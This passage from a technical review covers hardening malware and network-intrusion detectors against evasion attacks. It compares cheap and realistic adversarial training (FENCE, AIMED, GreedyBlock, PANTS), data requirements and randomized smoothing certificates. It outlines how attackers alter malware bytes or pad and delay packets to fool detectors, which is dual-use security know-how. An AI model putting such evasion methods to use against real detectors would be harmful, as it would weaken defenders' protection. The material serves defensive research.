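Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened one copy of each detector with examples that take little compute to generate, and another with the same number of realistic ones. They then attacked both copies with the realistic attack. The table gives robust accuracy for one botnet dataset, one dataset of offensive tweets and the malware dataset.

| Detector and realistic attack | No hardening | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
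|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Text, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

In the botnet experiments, a neural network trained for ten passes against five-step attacks. PGD training protected it completely against FENCE on all three datasets and reduced ordinary performance less than FENCE training did. On the Virut dataset, the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation, fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE.

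The malware detector was a random forest, a kind of tree ensemble, with 24,222 features. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained it on 1,500 examples from each attack. At the times above, generating that many takes 3 seconds with PGD and 19 hours with AIMED. The PGD examples had almost no effect, and those from MoEvA2 slightly lowered robust accuracy. Using 6,000 quickly generated examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. For text, the misspelled examples gave about a quarter of the improvement from synonyms, and training for 20 passes instead of 5 did not close the gap.

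To explain these results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes that the two kinds of attack made to the same inputs. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Their second measure, aggressiveness, is the distance from the original input x to the altered input x′, divided by the distance from x to the nearest correctly classified example x* of the class that the attacker wants to imitate:

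aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, x*).

| Detector | Cosine similarity, cheap to realistic | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Text (offensive tweets) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that easily generated examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction and aggressiveness. This fits the malware result but does not explain the text result, where the two attacks match closely on both measures, yet the easily generated examples gave only partial protection. They attribute the gap to the synonym examples covering more of the model's internal representation space than the misspellings did.

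The size of the perturbation set may explain much of the difference between botnets and malware. FENCE worked within the same L2 budget as PGD, so its examples lay inside the set that PGD training was meant to cover. AIMED's changes were about 2,000 times as large as PGD's, so they fell far outside it. Changes this large are realistic for malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that attackers can alter almost any static-analysis feature by adding useless sections or system calls to a program. PGD also had to attack a substitute neural network, because a random forest has no useful gradients. The malware experiment therefore shows that small, transferred feature changes don't help, but it doesn't show whether larger unrealistic changes would.

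### Malware detectors that read raw bytes

Work on raw-byte detectors provides some evidence on that question. These detectors convert each byte into an embedding, so gradient attacks on them face the same obstacle as attacks on a language model's tokens. An attack that keeps the program working also has to disassemble it, look for safe edits in each function and keep those that move the detector's score in the attacker's favour. This analysis takes most of the time, so the K + 1 formula no longer predicts how long training takes. Lucas and colleagues conclude that free training and single-step attacks can't be used here either.

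In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained classifiers against attacks that use the three kinds of edit described earlier: instruction replacement, displacement of code blocks, and appending bytes, which takes the least computation. At full strength, the replacement attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One pass of training needed 55,000 batches with four adversarial examples each, so generating the examples at that rate would have taken about 31 years of computing.

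To reduce this, they stopped the replacement and displacement attacks after one to ten rounds of edits instead of 200. They also fixed slow code, which made a five-round replacement attack 16 times faster, and ran more than 140 workers on 13 servers. A training pass then took between one and ten days.

Training on weak versions of an attack gave most of the protection against the full version. Training with a single round of displacement took 28 seconds per example and cut the success rate of the 200-round attack from 90% to 30%. Ten rounds took 101 seconds and cut it to about 10%. In a comparison with up to five rounds, random edits of the same kind reduced the success rate only to 78%, while edits guided by the model's gradients reduced it to 13%.

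Stopping displacement training early left the detector worse at catching unaltered malware. After 10,000 batches, training had already cut the attack's success rate to 21%, compared with 14% after the full 55,000. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector then caught only 89.8% of unaltered malware, compared with 94.8% at the end of training and 96.1% before hardening. Training with larger edits could also reduce detection. Appending up to 5% of a file's size, instead of 1%, lowered detection of unaltered malware to 17%.

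In their 2024 paper, Lucas and colleagues estimate that this kind of training takes 12 to 463 CPU-days per model, and 174 for the best one. Their alternative, GreedyBlock training, no longer requires the altered files to run. It alters one file in each batch as follows:

1. Choose a budget, such as 1% of the file's bytes, and divide it into one to five contiguous blocks.
2. Estimate how much each byte contributes to the prediction and place the blocks where the contribution is largest.
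3. Fill the blocks with random bytes.
4. Move the embeddings of these bytes in the direction that raises the loss, then replace each with the nearest valid byte.
5. Repeat step 4 up to ten times, or until the detector gets the file wrong.

An earlier method, Greedy training, scattered the altered bytes through the file and changed half of each batch. It reduced attack success but badly damaged ordinary accuracy. GreedyBlock training instead alters contiguous blocks, which look more like the code and data that real attacks insert. It also uses dropout, which randomly sets some inputs and internal values to zero during training, so that the detector relies less on a few bytes.

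The table compares the most robust model from each method. Robustness is the share of 100 malicious files that the detector still catches under the most successful of seven attack settings. Detection is the share of unaltered malware caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Robustness | Detection | CPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1% | 96% | – |
| Instruction replacement | 6% | 96% | 341 |
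| Displacement | 29% | 93% | 117 |
| Appended bytes | 20% | 87% | 6 |
| All three attacks | 67% | 91% | 173 |
| Greedy | 21% | 76% | 2 |
| GreedyBlock | 83% | 96% | 11 |

GreedyBlock training beat the five earlier hardening methods by an average of 54 percentage points in robustness and 7 in detection. Lucas and colleagues report that it used 91% less computation on average than the earlier methods, excluding the two that were fast but weak, and 94% less than training on all three attacks. The estimates for the older methods count only the time spent generating examples, so the true reduction is probably larger.

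However, the 11 days cover one training run, and Lucas and colleagues chose the winner from 375 models after attacking all of them on the same 100 files. Choosing the best of so many noisy scores may have inflated the 83% by several points, though probably not by the full 16-point lead. Most of the 375 models took at most a little over 11 days to train, and a defender who repeats the search should expect to do many such runs. On a second architecture, AvastNet, GreedyBlock training again produced a far more robust model than adversarial training, but none of the models it was compared with had been trained on appended bytes.

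These results show that training examples for malware detectors don't have to be working programs. GreedyBlock's examples succeed where the PGD examples of Dyrmishi and colleagues failed, probably because they imitate the structure of real attacks and change enough of the file. Protection against other kinds of file changes is less certain. Lucas and colleagues' 2023 model, trained on all three attacks, had 49% robust accuracy against a set of different changes, compared with 23% for the unhardened model.

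### Turning gradient attacks into feasible packets

For network traffic, Jin and Apostolaki keep the gradient attack and repair its output. Their system, PANTS, uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. PANTS first runs PGD on a flow's features or, if the model has no gradients, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. It then ranks the features by how far the attack moved them and tries to reproduce the largest changes with real packets.

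Suppose a flow has three packets, with gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds and lengths of 100, 400 and 100 bytes. The attacker sends the first and third packets, and can delay or pad them. To keep the flow useful, the total delay may not exceed 20% of its duration, which is 12 milliseconds here. PGD proposes three new feature values, and the solver handles them in order:

1. A mean gap of 23 milliseconds requires 9 milliseconds of added delay, so the solver finds a solution and PANTS keeps this condition.
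2. A longest gap of 45 milliseconds would require delaying the third packet by 15 milliseconds. No solution exists, and PANTS drops the condition.
3. A mean length of 300 bytes requires 300 bytes of padding across the two packets, which is possible within the usual limit of 1,500 bytes per packet.

PANTS then computes the features of the resulting packets and checks whether the classifier mislabels the packets. Dropping a condition can make the attack fail, but the attacker can always produce the resulting packets. If the solver runs out of time on a long flow, PANTS splits the flow into chunks and solves them separately.

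To harden a trained classifier, PANTS generates altered flows against it, adds them to the training data and trains the classifier further. It repeats this adversarial retraining for several rounds, and the method also works for random forests. PANTS also keeps altered flows that failed to fool the classifier, since these still lie closer to the boundary between classes than the originals.

Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on VPN detection, application identification and video-quality estimation, with four kinds of model. Training with PANTS improved robustness by an average of 52.7% across three attacks, compared with 21.8% for training with Amoeba, an attack based on reinforcement learning. These percentages appear to be relative falls in attack success, which would mean that many attacks still work. Robustness also improved against some attackers who could alter the traffic more than those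 used in training. Accuracy on unaltered traffic mostly held up, but the lowest accuracy among the VPN detectors fell from 89.0% to 86.0%. None of the three tasks is intrusion detection, and the datasets contain only 7,134 to 37,274 samples.

On application identification, Jin and Apostolaki also compared PANTS with PGD. Adding PGD vectors to the training data in rounds did not make the models robust. Standard adversarial training with PGD made them robust but lowered their ordinary accuracy. In the botnet experiments, where PGD worked perfectly, Dyrmishi and colleagues generated new PGD examples throughout training, which may explain why their result differs from that of training in rounds. They also stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, which may explain why their detectors lost so little ordinary performance. Together, the two studies suggest that PGD vectors, which take little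 computation to generate, can protect flow classifiers if the defender keeps generating them as the model learns.

PANTS generates about 1.7 examples a second on servers with 20 processor cores, and about 0.3 in the slowest cases. At these speeds, generating one example for each of the operator's 10 million flows would take 68 to 386 days. Generating one for each of the 74,000 malicious flows would take between 12 hours and 3 days. But Jin and Apostolaki used between 1.16 and 180 examples per original flow, so the real time could be many times longer. The operator would also need the size, direction and timing of every packet, which the 1-gigabyte table of flow features does not contain.

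The operator can reuse altered flows across models to some extent. For most pairs of model types in the application task, more than half of the flows that fooled one model also fooled the other. The operator could therefore generate examples against the small network and use them to retrain the language model.

### Choosing between cheap and realistic examples

A defender can settle the question with a small trial before paying for a full training run:

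1. Generate realistic attacks on about 1,000 malicious records held out from training. At the speeds above, this takes 16 minutes with FENCE, 10 minutes to an hour with PANTS, and about 13 hours with AIMED. If few of them succeed, hardening may not be worth its cost.
2. Run the cheap attack on the same records and compare the changes. If the realistic changes are much larger, widen the perturbation set. If they affect different features or come in blocks, change the cheap attack to imitate them.
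3. Harden a trial model with cheap examples, generating new ones as it learns if the model allows it. Then run the realistic attack again on the hardened model, because old examples may fail merely because the model has changed.
4. If robust accuracy rises enough and the false-positive rate stays acceptable, use cheap examples for the full run. If it doesn't move, generating more of the same examples is unlikely to help. In the experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues, four times as many made no difference for malware or text.
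5. If no cheap attack works, generate realistic examples for the malicious class only. Start with weak versions of the attack and strengthen them only if the tests show a need.

PGD restricted to the 14 controllable features is the natural first choice for the operator's small network, with PANTS or FENCE reserved for testing. For a raw-byte malware detector, GreedyBlock training is a better starting point than feature-space PGD or months of generating working programs.

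## How much data robust training needs and where it can come from

Adversarial training creates each adversarial example by altering a labelled flow or file, which gives the detector another training example but no new attack. Both theory and experiments suggest that robust training needs more original records than ordinary training does.

### Why robustness can need more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple kind of data. Each input has d features and a label y of +1 or −1. The average input is a vector θ for class +1 and −θ for class −1. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. Each feature also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4).

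One labelled example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier here. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as a weight vector w, and classifies each new input x by the sign of the weighted sum w · x. With high probability, this classifier misclassifies at most 1% of inputs.

Robustness takes more examples because the noise in the weights helps the attacker. A rough calculation that ignores constants shows how many:

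1. If the learner averages n examples, the noise in each weight is about d^(1/4)/√n.
2. The weighted sum for an unaltered input is about d in size.
3. An attacker who shifts every feature by ε can change the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. While noise dominates the weights, this is about ε × d × d^(1/4)/√n.
4. The attack fails if this change is smaller than d, which requires n > ε²√d.

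Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robust learning when the budget ε is at most ¼. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. When ε is below ¼d^(−1/4), a single example is enough for robust learning too.

| Input | √d | Budget below which robustness needs no extra data |
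|---|---|---|
| 25 flow features | 5 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 bytes | 100 | 0.025 |
| 1 million bytes | 1,000 | 0.008 |

At the same perturbation budget, a detector that reads 10,000 bytes would need about 20 times as many examples as one that reads 25 features. This is only a rough guide for malware, because the theorem covers small changes to every input value, while a malware author changes some bytes completely and leaves the rest alone.

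The operator's budget of 0.05 also has to be converted before it can be compared with the table. In the theorem, the class averages lie about 1 on either side of zero, so the budget must be divided by half the distance between the averages of harmless and malicious flows. If those averages were at opposite ends of the range, the converted budget would be 0.1, just under the threshold. If they were 0.2 apart, it would be 0.5, which the theorem doesn't cover.

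Robust learning can be hard even with few features. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a case where all but one of the features are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary lookup table maps them to the label. The last feature repeats the label at a tiny scale. An ordinary learner uses the last feature and is always right, but an attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the table.

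With 25 features, the table has 2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million entries. Ten million random flows would reveal about 45% of them, and guessing the rest would give a robust accuracy of about 72%. With 31 features and the same number of flows, robust accuracy would fall below 51%.

Real traffic is very different from a random table, but it can also contain useful information at a very small scale, which is what makes the random table hard. Min-max scaling can shrink useful differences to that scale. In UNSW-NB15, the difference between 844 and 8,000 bytes becomes 0.0005 of the range. This is a hundredth of the operator's budget of 0.05, so a robust model can't use the difference, although an ordinary model can. If the operator took logarithms first, the same difference would cover about 0.14 of the range, which is enough for a robust model to use.

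Prach and Lampert found small-scale information in images too. They removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training with too little data leads to robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the training data. The robust error on test images fell to its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, continued training raised the robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

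Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this failure also affects PGD training, but regular tests on held-out data detect both. Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network than the one above, held out 1,000 images and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Its test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set itself. Penalties on large weights, masking parts of the images and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping.

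Only more data clearly improved on early stopping alone. Adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, lowered the best error to 40.2%. The error still varied widely from one training pass to the next, so early stopping remained necessary.

The operator has to choose the held-out flows carefully. If 0.74% of the traffic is malicious, 1,000 random flows contain about seven malicious ones, which is too few to measure robust accuracy reliably. With 1,000 malicious flows, the operator could measure it to within about 3 percentage points.

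Robust overfitting may be a risk even with only 20 passes over 10 million flows if the operator balances the classes. When malicious flows fill half of every batch, each one appears about 68 times as often as it otherwise would, or about 1,350 times over the 20 passes.

### What the scaling studies measured

The best measurements of how robustness grows with data and computation come from CIFAR-10. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models with different sizes, losses and numbers of attack steps. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation grew as computation to the power 0.01, so ten times the computation raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Runs that included a million generated images scaled much better.

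The study also found published results hard to reproduce. A training recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% reached 59.92% in the reproduction, a difference larger than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the amount of data as well. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

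L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

With good generated images, the best use of extra computation is to increase the number of parameters (N) and the number of images (D) at about the same rate. Four times the computation should go towards about twice the parameters and twice the images. With the worst generator in the study, the best split for the same increase was about 2.8 times the parameters and 1.5 times the images, because extra poor images help less.

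Earlier record models had been too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size of the previous record model, using the same computation, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run reached 73.71% using 500 million training samples, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the original CIFAR-10 images. It took more than 10²¹ operations, the same order of magnitude as adversarially training the operator's language model.

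Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. People who checked the 2,629 altered images that the record model got wrong found that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

The record has barely moved since. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, still ranked the 73.71% model first. A modified version of that model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026) still describes the 2024 result as the state of the art. Progress on smaller networks has also been slow. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised one network's robust accuracy from 67.31%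 to 67.86% by also training it on a diffusion model's internal features.

Some of this should carry over to security data. Data and model size should grow together, and extra computation brings little benefit without new data. A detector that has to keep up with live traffic can also benefit from a smaller model trained for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a model half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

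The operator's small network may be too small. It has about 850 flows per parameter, while the record image model had roughly one or two images per parameter. With hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, the network would have about twelve times as many parameters, and 20 adversarial passes would still take only about 22 minutes of arithmetic.

The percentages don't carry over to intrusion datasets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, and generators can produce convincing new ones, while intrusion datasets have very uneven class sizes and convincing new attacks are harder to produce. The problem of altered images losing their original meaning probably also arises with network flows, which may no longer carry out their attack once altered.

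### Data and certified training

More data also helps certified defences. Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast the output can change with the input and so provide certificates directly. They used subsets of CIFAR-10 and made more passes over the smaller ones, so every run used the same computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, while extra computation without extra data helped much less.

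Adding generated images brought further gains. Brau and colleagues report that generated data has added up to 8 points of certified accuracy in some studies. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of the amount of data, another 5 points always requires doubling the dataset.

The networks had enough capacity to fit the training images almost perfectly, with large certificates, when trained for long enough, but they did much worse on new images. Networks designed for images reached similar certified accuracy to plain multilayer networks. That makes it more plausible that the result applies to flows, which have no image structure.

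### Where extra data can come from

Unlabelled traffic is the most plentiful source, since the operator receives another 10 million flows every day. The usual method is to train an ordinary detector, use it to label the new flows, and run adversarial training on the old and new flows together. Rice and colleagues used this method to get their improvement on CIFAR-10.

The method is riskier for an intrusion detector because attacks are rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught all 74,000 of the day's attacks would also flag about 99,000 harmless flows, so 57% of its "malicious" labels would be wrong. Any attacks a detector missed would enter the training set as harmless, and adversarial training would then teach the new model to accept altered versions of them too. Unlabelled traffic is therefore a good source of varied harmless flows but a poor source of attacks, unless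 an analyst checks the alerts.

Generated data avoids the labelling step, because the defender can have a generator produce examples of a given class. For images, the quality of the generator matters at least as much as the number of examples. The table lists RobustBench results for one network, WideResNet-28-10. The training methods also vary, so the data explains only part of the differences in results.

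| Extra training images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled real images (2019) | 59.5% |
| 1 million generated images (2021) | 60.7% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 63.4% |
| 20 million images from a better generator (2023) | 67.3% |

The evidence for network traffic is less encouraging. Jin and Apostolaki compared adversarial flows from PANTS with synthetic traffic from NetShare, a generator that learns to imitate recorded packet traces. They added each kind to the training data of classifiers that identify applications. NetShare's traffic was 92% less effective than PANTS's at hardening a random forest and a convolutional network, and 99% less effective for a transformer. It did not harden a plain multilayer network at all.

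This result is not surprising, because NetShare produces typical traffic, while an attacker looks for unusual traffic that the model gets wrong. It also doesn't contradict the image studies, which ran PGD on every generated image during training, whereas Jin and Apostolaki used the synthetic flows unaltered. Their experiment shows that synthetic traffic can't replace adversarial examples, but synthetic flows might still be useful starting points for them. The generator would have to produce attacks that work, and Jin and Apostolaki warn that imitated malicious traffic may be harmless.

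Adversarial copies keep the label of the original, so no analyst has to label them. They add examples within the perturbation set around each known attack, but no information about attacks outside those sets, such as the unseen families in Zaro's tests. The same is true of the noisy copies that defenders use to train models for randomized smoothing.

A defender with very little data can also transfer robustness from another model. Huang (2025), in *Research on Key Techniques for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trains a small intrusion detector to imitate the internal representations of a robust source model. Extra layers match the two models' dimensions, so the models can have different features and structures. Huang reports leading robustness for lightweight detectors with limited training data. The defender would still need a robust source model from a related task.

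### Rare attacks, duplicates and wrong labels

The size of a security dataset says little about how many attacks it contains. These are the creators' published counts for some of the categories in the complete UNSW-NB15 dataset:

| Category | Flows | Share of all flows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 2,218,761 | 87.4% |
| Generic attacks | 215,481 | 8.5% |
| Exploits | 44,525 | 1.8% |
| Backdoors | 2,329 | 0.09% |
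| Shellcode | 1,511 | 0.06% |
| Worms | 174 | 0.007% |

In a dataset of 2.5 million flows, two-thirds of the attack flows belong to a single category, and only 174 flows are worms. The official training split has 130 of the worms and the test split has 44. A robust accuracy of 50% measured on 44 flows could easily be off by 15 points in either direction.

Even these counts can overstate the variety of attacks, because some attacks produce thousands of almost identical flows. Suppose that 60,000 of the operator's 74,000 malicious flows come from one port scan and 12,000 from one flood of connection requests. Only 2,000 flows, or 0.02% of the dataset, would come from other attacks. If those were split evenly among ten types of attack, each type would have 200 examples, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10. If certified accuracy on flows also rose by 5 points with each doubling of the data,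 that difference alone would lower it by about 23 points.

The operator should therefore remove duplicates before splitting the data. Otherwise, copies of the same flow end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector appears more robust than it is. Cleaning the data would also cut adversarial training of the language model from 53 days to about 43 if 18% of the operator's flows were unusable, the share that Zaro removed from CIC-IDS2017.

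Wrong labels do more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because the model is trained to give the wrong answer throughout the perturbation set around a mislabelled example, not just at the example itself. Correct labels can also conflict if the perturbation budget is too large. If a harmless and a malicious flow agree on the 11 features that the attacker can't change and differ by at most 2ε = 0.1 on each of the other 14, their perturbation sets overlap and no model can be robust on both.

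The operator can look for such pairs before training. Checking 74,000 malicious flows against 9.9 million harmless ones on 25 features takes about 2 × 10¹³ comparisons, or less than a minute at 10¹² a second. Each pair points to a wrong label, a missing feature or an unrealistic budget. If there are many pairs, more training data won't help until the operator fixes the cause.

Labelling traffic correctly is slow. Benchmark creators often launch the attacks themselves and label traffic by its source and time, which can mislabel harmless traffic from the attacking machines. Operators can't label real attacks this way because they don't know the source and time in advance. If an analyst needs five minutes per flow, checking all 74,000 malicious flows would take about 6,200 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, and the traffic would change in the meantime. Analysts can instead group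 near-identical flows and check one from each group. In the example above, checking the 2,000 remaining flows and a few samples from the scan and the flood would take about a month.

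## Randomized smoothing: how it certifies a prediction and what each certificate costs

Randomized smoothing is a certified defence that takes about as much computation to train as an ordinary detector, but each certified prediction takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier, including the operator's language model.

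### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

The defender starts with a trained model f, the base classifier. To classify an input x, the defender adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and takes the majority vote. The smoothed classifier g is the ideal version of this vote, with unlimited copies:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

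Under N(0, σ²I), every feature receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not the base classifier f, so the defender also has to use the vote when the system is deployed.

Let p be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

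R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 3.09 for 99.9%. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The proof rests on the fact that the noisy copies form a cloud around x. An attacker who changes x moves the whole cloud, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. The proof works out the fastest possible change:

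1. Suppose f labels a share p of the cloud "malicious", and the attacker moves x by a distance r in some direction. Points further along that direction become more likely and points behind become less likely. The ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on how far along that direction a point lies.
2. In the worst case for the defender, all the points that f labels "harmless" lie where the likelihood grows most. They then fill everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction.
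3. For a share p of the original cloud to lie on the near side, this boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x.
4. The attacker's change moves the centre of the cloud a distance r towards the boundary. "Malicious" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, which happens at r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

In the example with p = 0.9, a change of 0.1 can reduce the malicious share to 81% at worst, and a change of 0.32 can reduce it to 50%.

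R is the largest radius that p alone can certify, because a classifier with exactly this flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R. Other classifiers may be much more robust than their certificates show. Cohen and colleagues construct one whose smoothed version never changes its answer, although its certified radius can be arbitrarily small. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) narrows this gap by calculating the radius from both p and a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

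### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on N new copies and count the votes k for that class. Reusing the first copies would bias the estimate, because the defender picked the class for doing well on them.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower confidence bound on p. This is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α. Smaller values of p would make such a good result even less likely.
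4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The failure probability α is the highest chance that the procedure returns a radius within which g's answer can change. The chance comes from the random noise, so it applies to each input separately, including inputs that an attacker chose. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001, which would allow an average of up to 10,000 invalid certificates a day on the operator's 10 million flows. Setting α to one in a million would reduce that to 10 and lower the largest possible radius at N = 10,000 only from 0.80 to 0.75.

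The certified radius has a ceiling because even a unanimous vote leaves some uncertainty about p. The probability that all N votes agree is p^N, and setting this equal to α gives a lower bound on p of α^(1/N). With α = 0.001 and N = 200, the bound is 0.001^(1/200) = 0.966, so the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × 1.83 = 0.46, however robust the classifier is.

The certified radius is smaller when the vote is divided. Suppose the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of a flow as malicious. The lower bound on p is 0.890, Φ⁻¹(0.890) is 1.23 and the radius is 0.31. An exact value of p = 0.9 would give a radius of 0.32, so ten times as many votes would barely increase it. The table gives the radius for σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

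| Votes (N) | All agree | 90% agree | 60% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.23 | abstains |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The operator wants a radius of 0.187, which requires a lower bound of 0.773. A unanimous vote of 27 copies is enough. With 200 copies, 173 must agree, and with 10,000, about 7,860 must. Large samples therefore matter mostly when a flow's votes are fairly close or the defender wants a much larger radius.

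Every vote takes one forward pass. For the operator's small network, 10,000 votes take 2.3 × 10⁸ operations, or about a quarter of a millisecond at the speed assumed earlier. The language model takes 0.02 seconds per 500-token flow, so 200 votes take 4 seconds and 10,000 take 200 seconds. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image, using 100,000 votes per image on one graphics card.

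A defender who needs only the smoothed prediction, without a radius, can use fewer votes. On ImageNet, this simpler procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the extra abstentions at 100 votes fell on images that the smoothed classifier would have misclassified. An attacker can cause abstentions by altering an input until the vote is nearly even, so the operator has to decide in advance whether an abstention raises an alert.

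### How much noise to add

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise hides information that the base classifier uses. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and 100,000 votes per image. The table gives certified accuracy, which at radius 0 is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
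|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% |

The zeros occur because, with 100,000 votes, the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

A defender who knows the required radius can work backwards to a noise level. For the operator's radius of 0.187, with α = 0.001:

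| σ | Lower bound needed on p | Fewest votes, if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.99% | about 76,000 |
| 0.10 | 96.9% | 222 |
| 0.25 | 77.3% | 27 |
| 0.50 | 64.6% | 16 |

A large σ looks best in the table, but it may distort the traffic too much. Under min-max scaling, σ = 0.25 typically changes the byte count of a UNSW-NB15 flow by 3.6 million, and the exploit flow described earlier sent only 844 bytes. If the operator takes logarithms before scaling, the same noise typically multiplies or divides the count by about 60, and σ = 0.1 does so by about 5. A σ near 0.1 on a logarithmic scale therefore seems a more sensible starting point, even though it requires more votes. The budget of 0.05 would then limit the factor by which a feature can change, as it does in Zaro's study.

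### Training on noisy data

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a classifier trained without noisy inputs usually misclassifies them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing with σ = 0.5 gave 63.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the base classifier had trained on noisy images. Without that training, accuracy was 8.4%, which is worse than random guessing among the ten classes.

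The remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every example each time it appears in training. Cohen and colleagues got the best results when they trained with the same amount of noise as they used for the vote, and too little training noise did more harm than too much.

Generating random noise takes almost no computation compared with a training step, so fine-tuning the language model for one noisy pass over the operator's 10 million flows would take about 6.9 days, the same as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 53 days for ten-step PGD. Noise training might need more than one pass, but it has no attack steps.

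Certifying predictions soon uses up the compute saved by avoiding PGD. PGD adds 40 operations per parameter and token, which equals 20 forward passes for each of the 10 million flows, or 200 million in total. At 10,000 votes per certificate, the operator would use that many forward passes to certify 20,000 flows, which arrive in under three minutes. At 200 votes, the same number of passes would certify a million flows, or about two and a half hours of traffic.

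### Covering an L∞ budget

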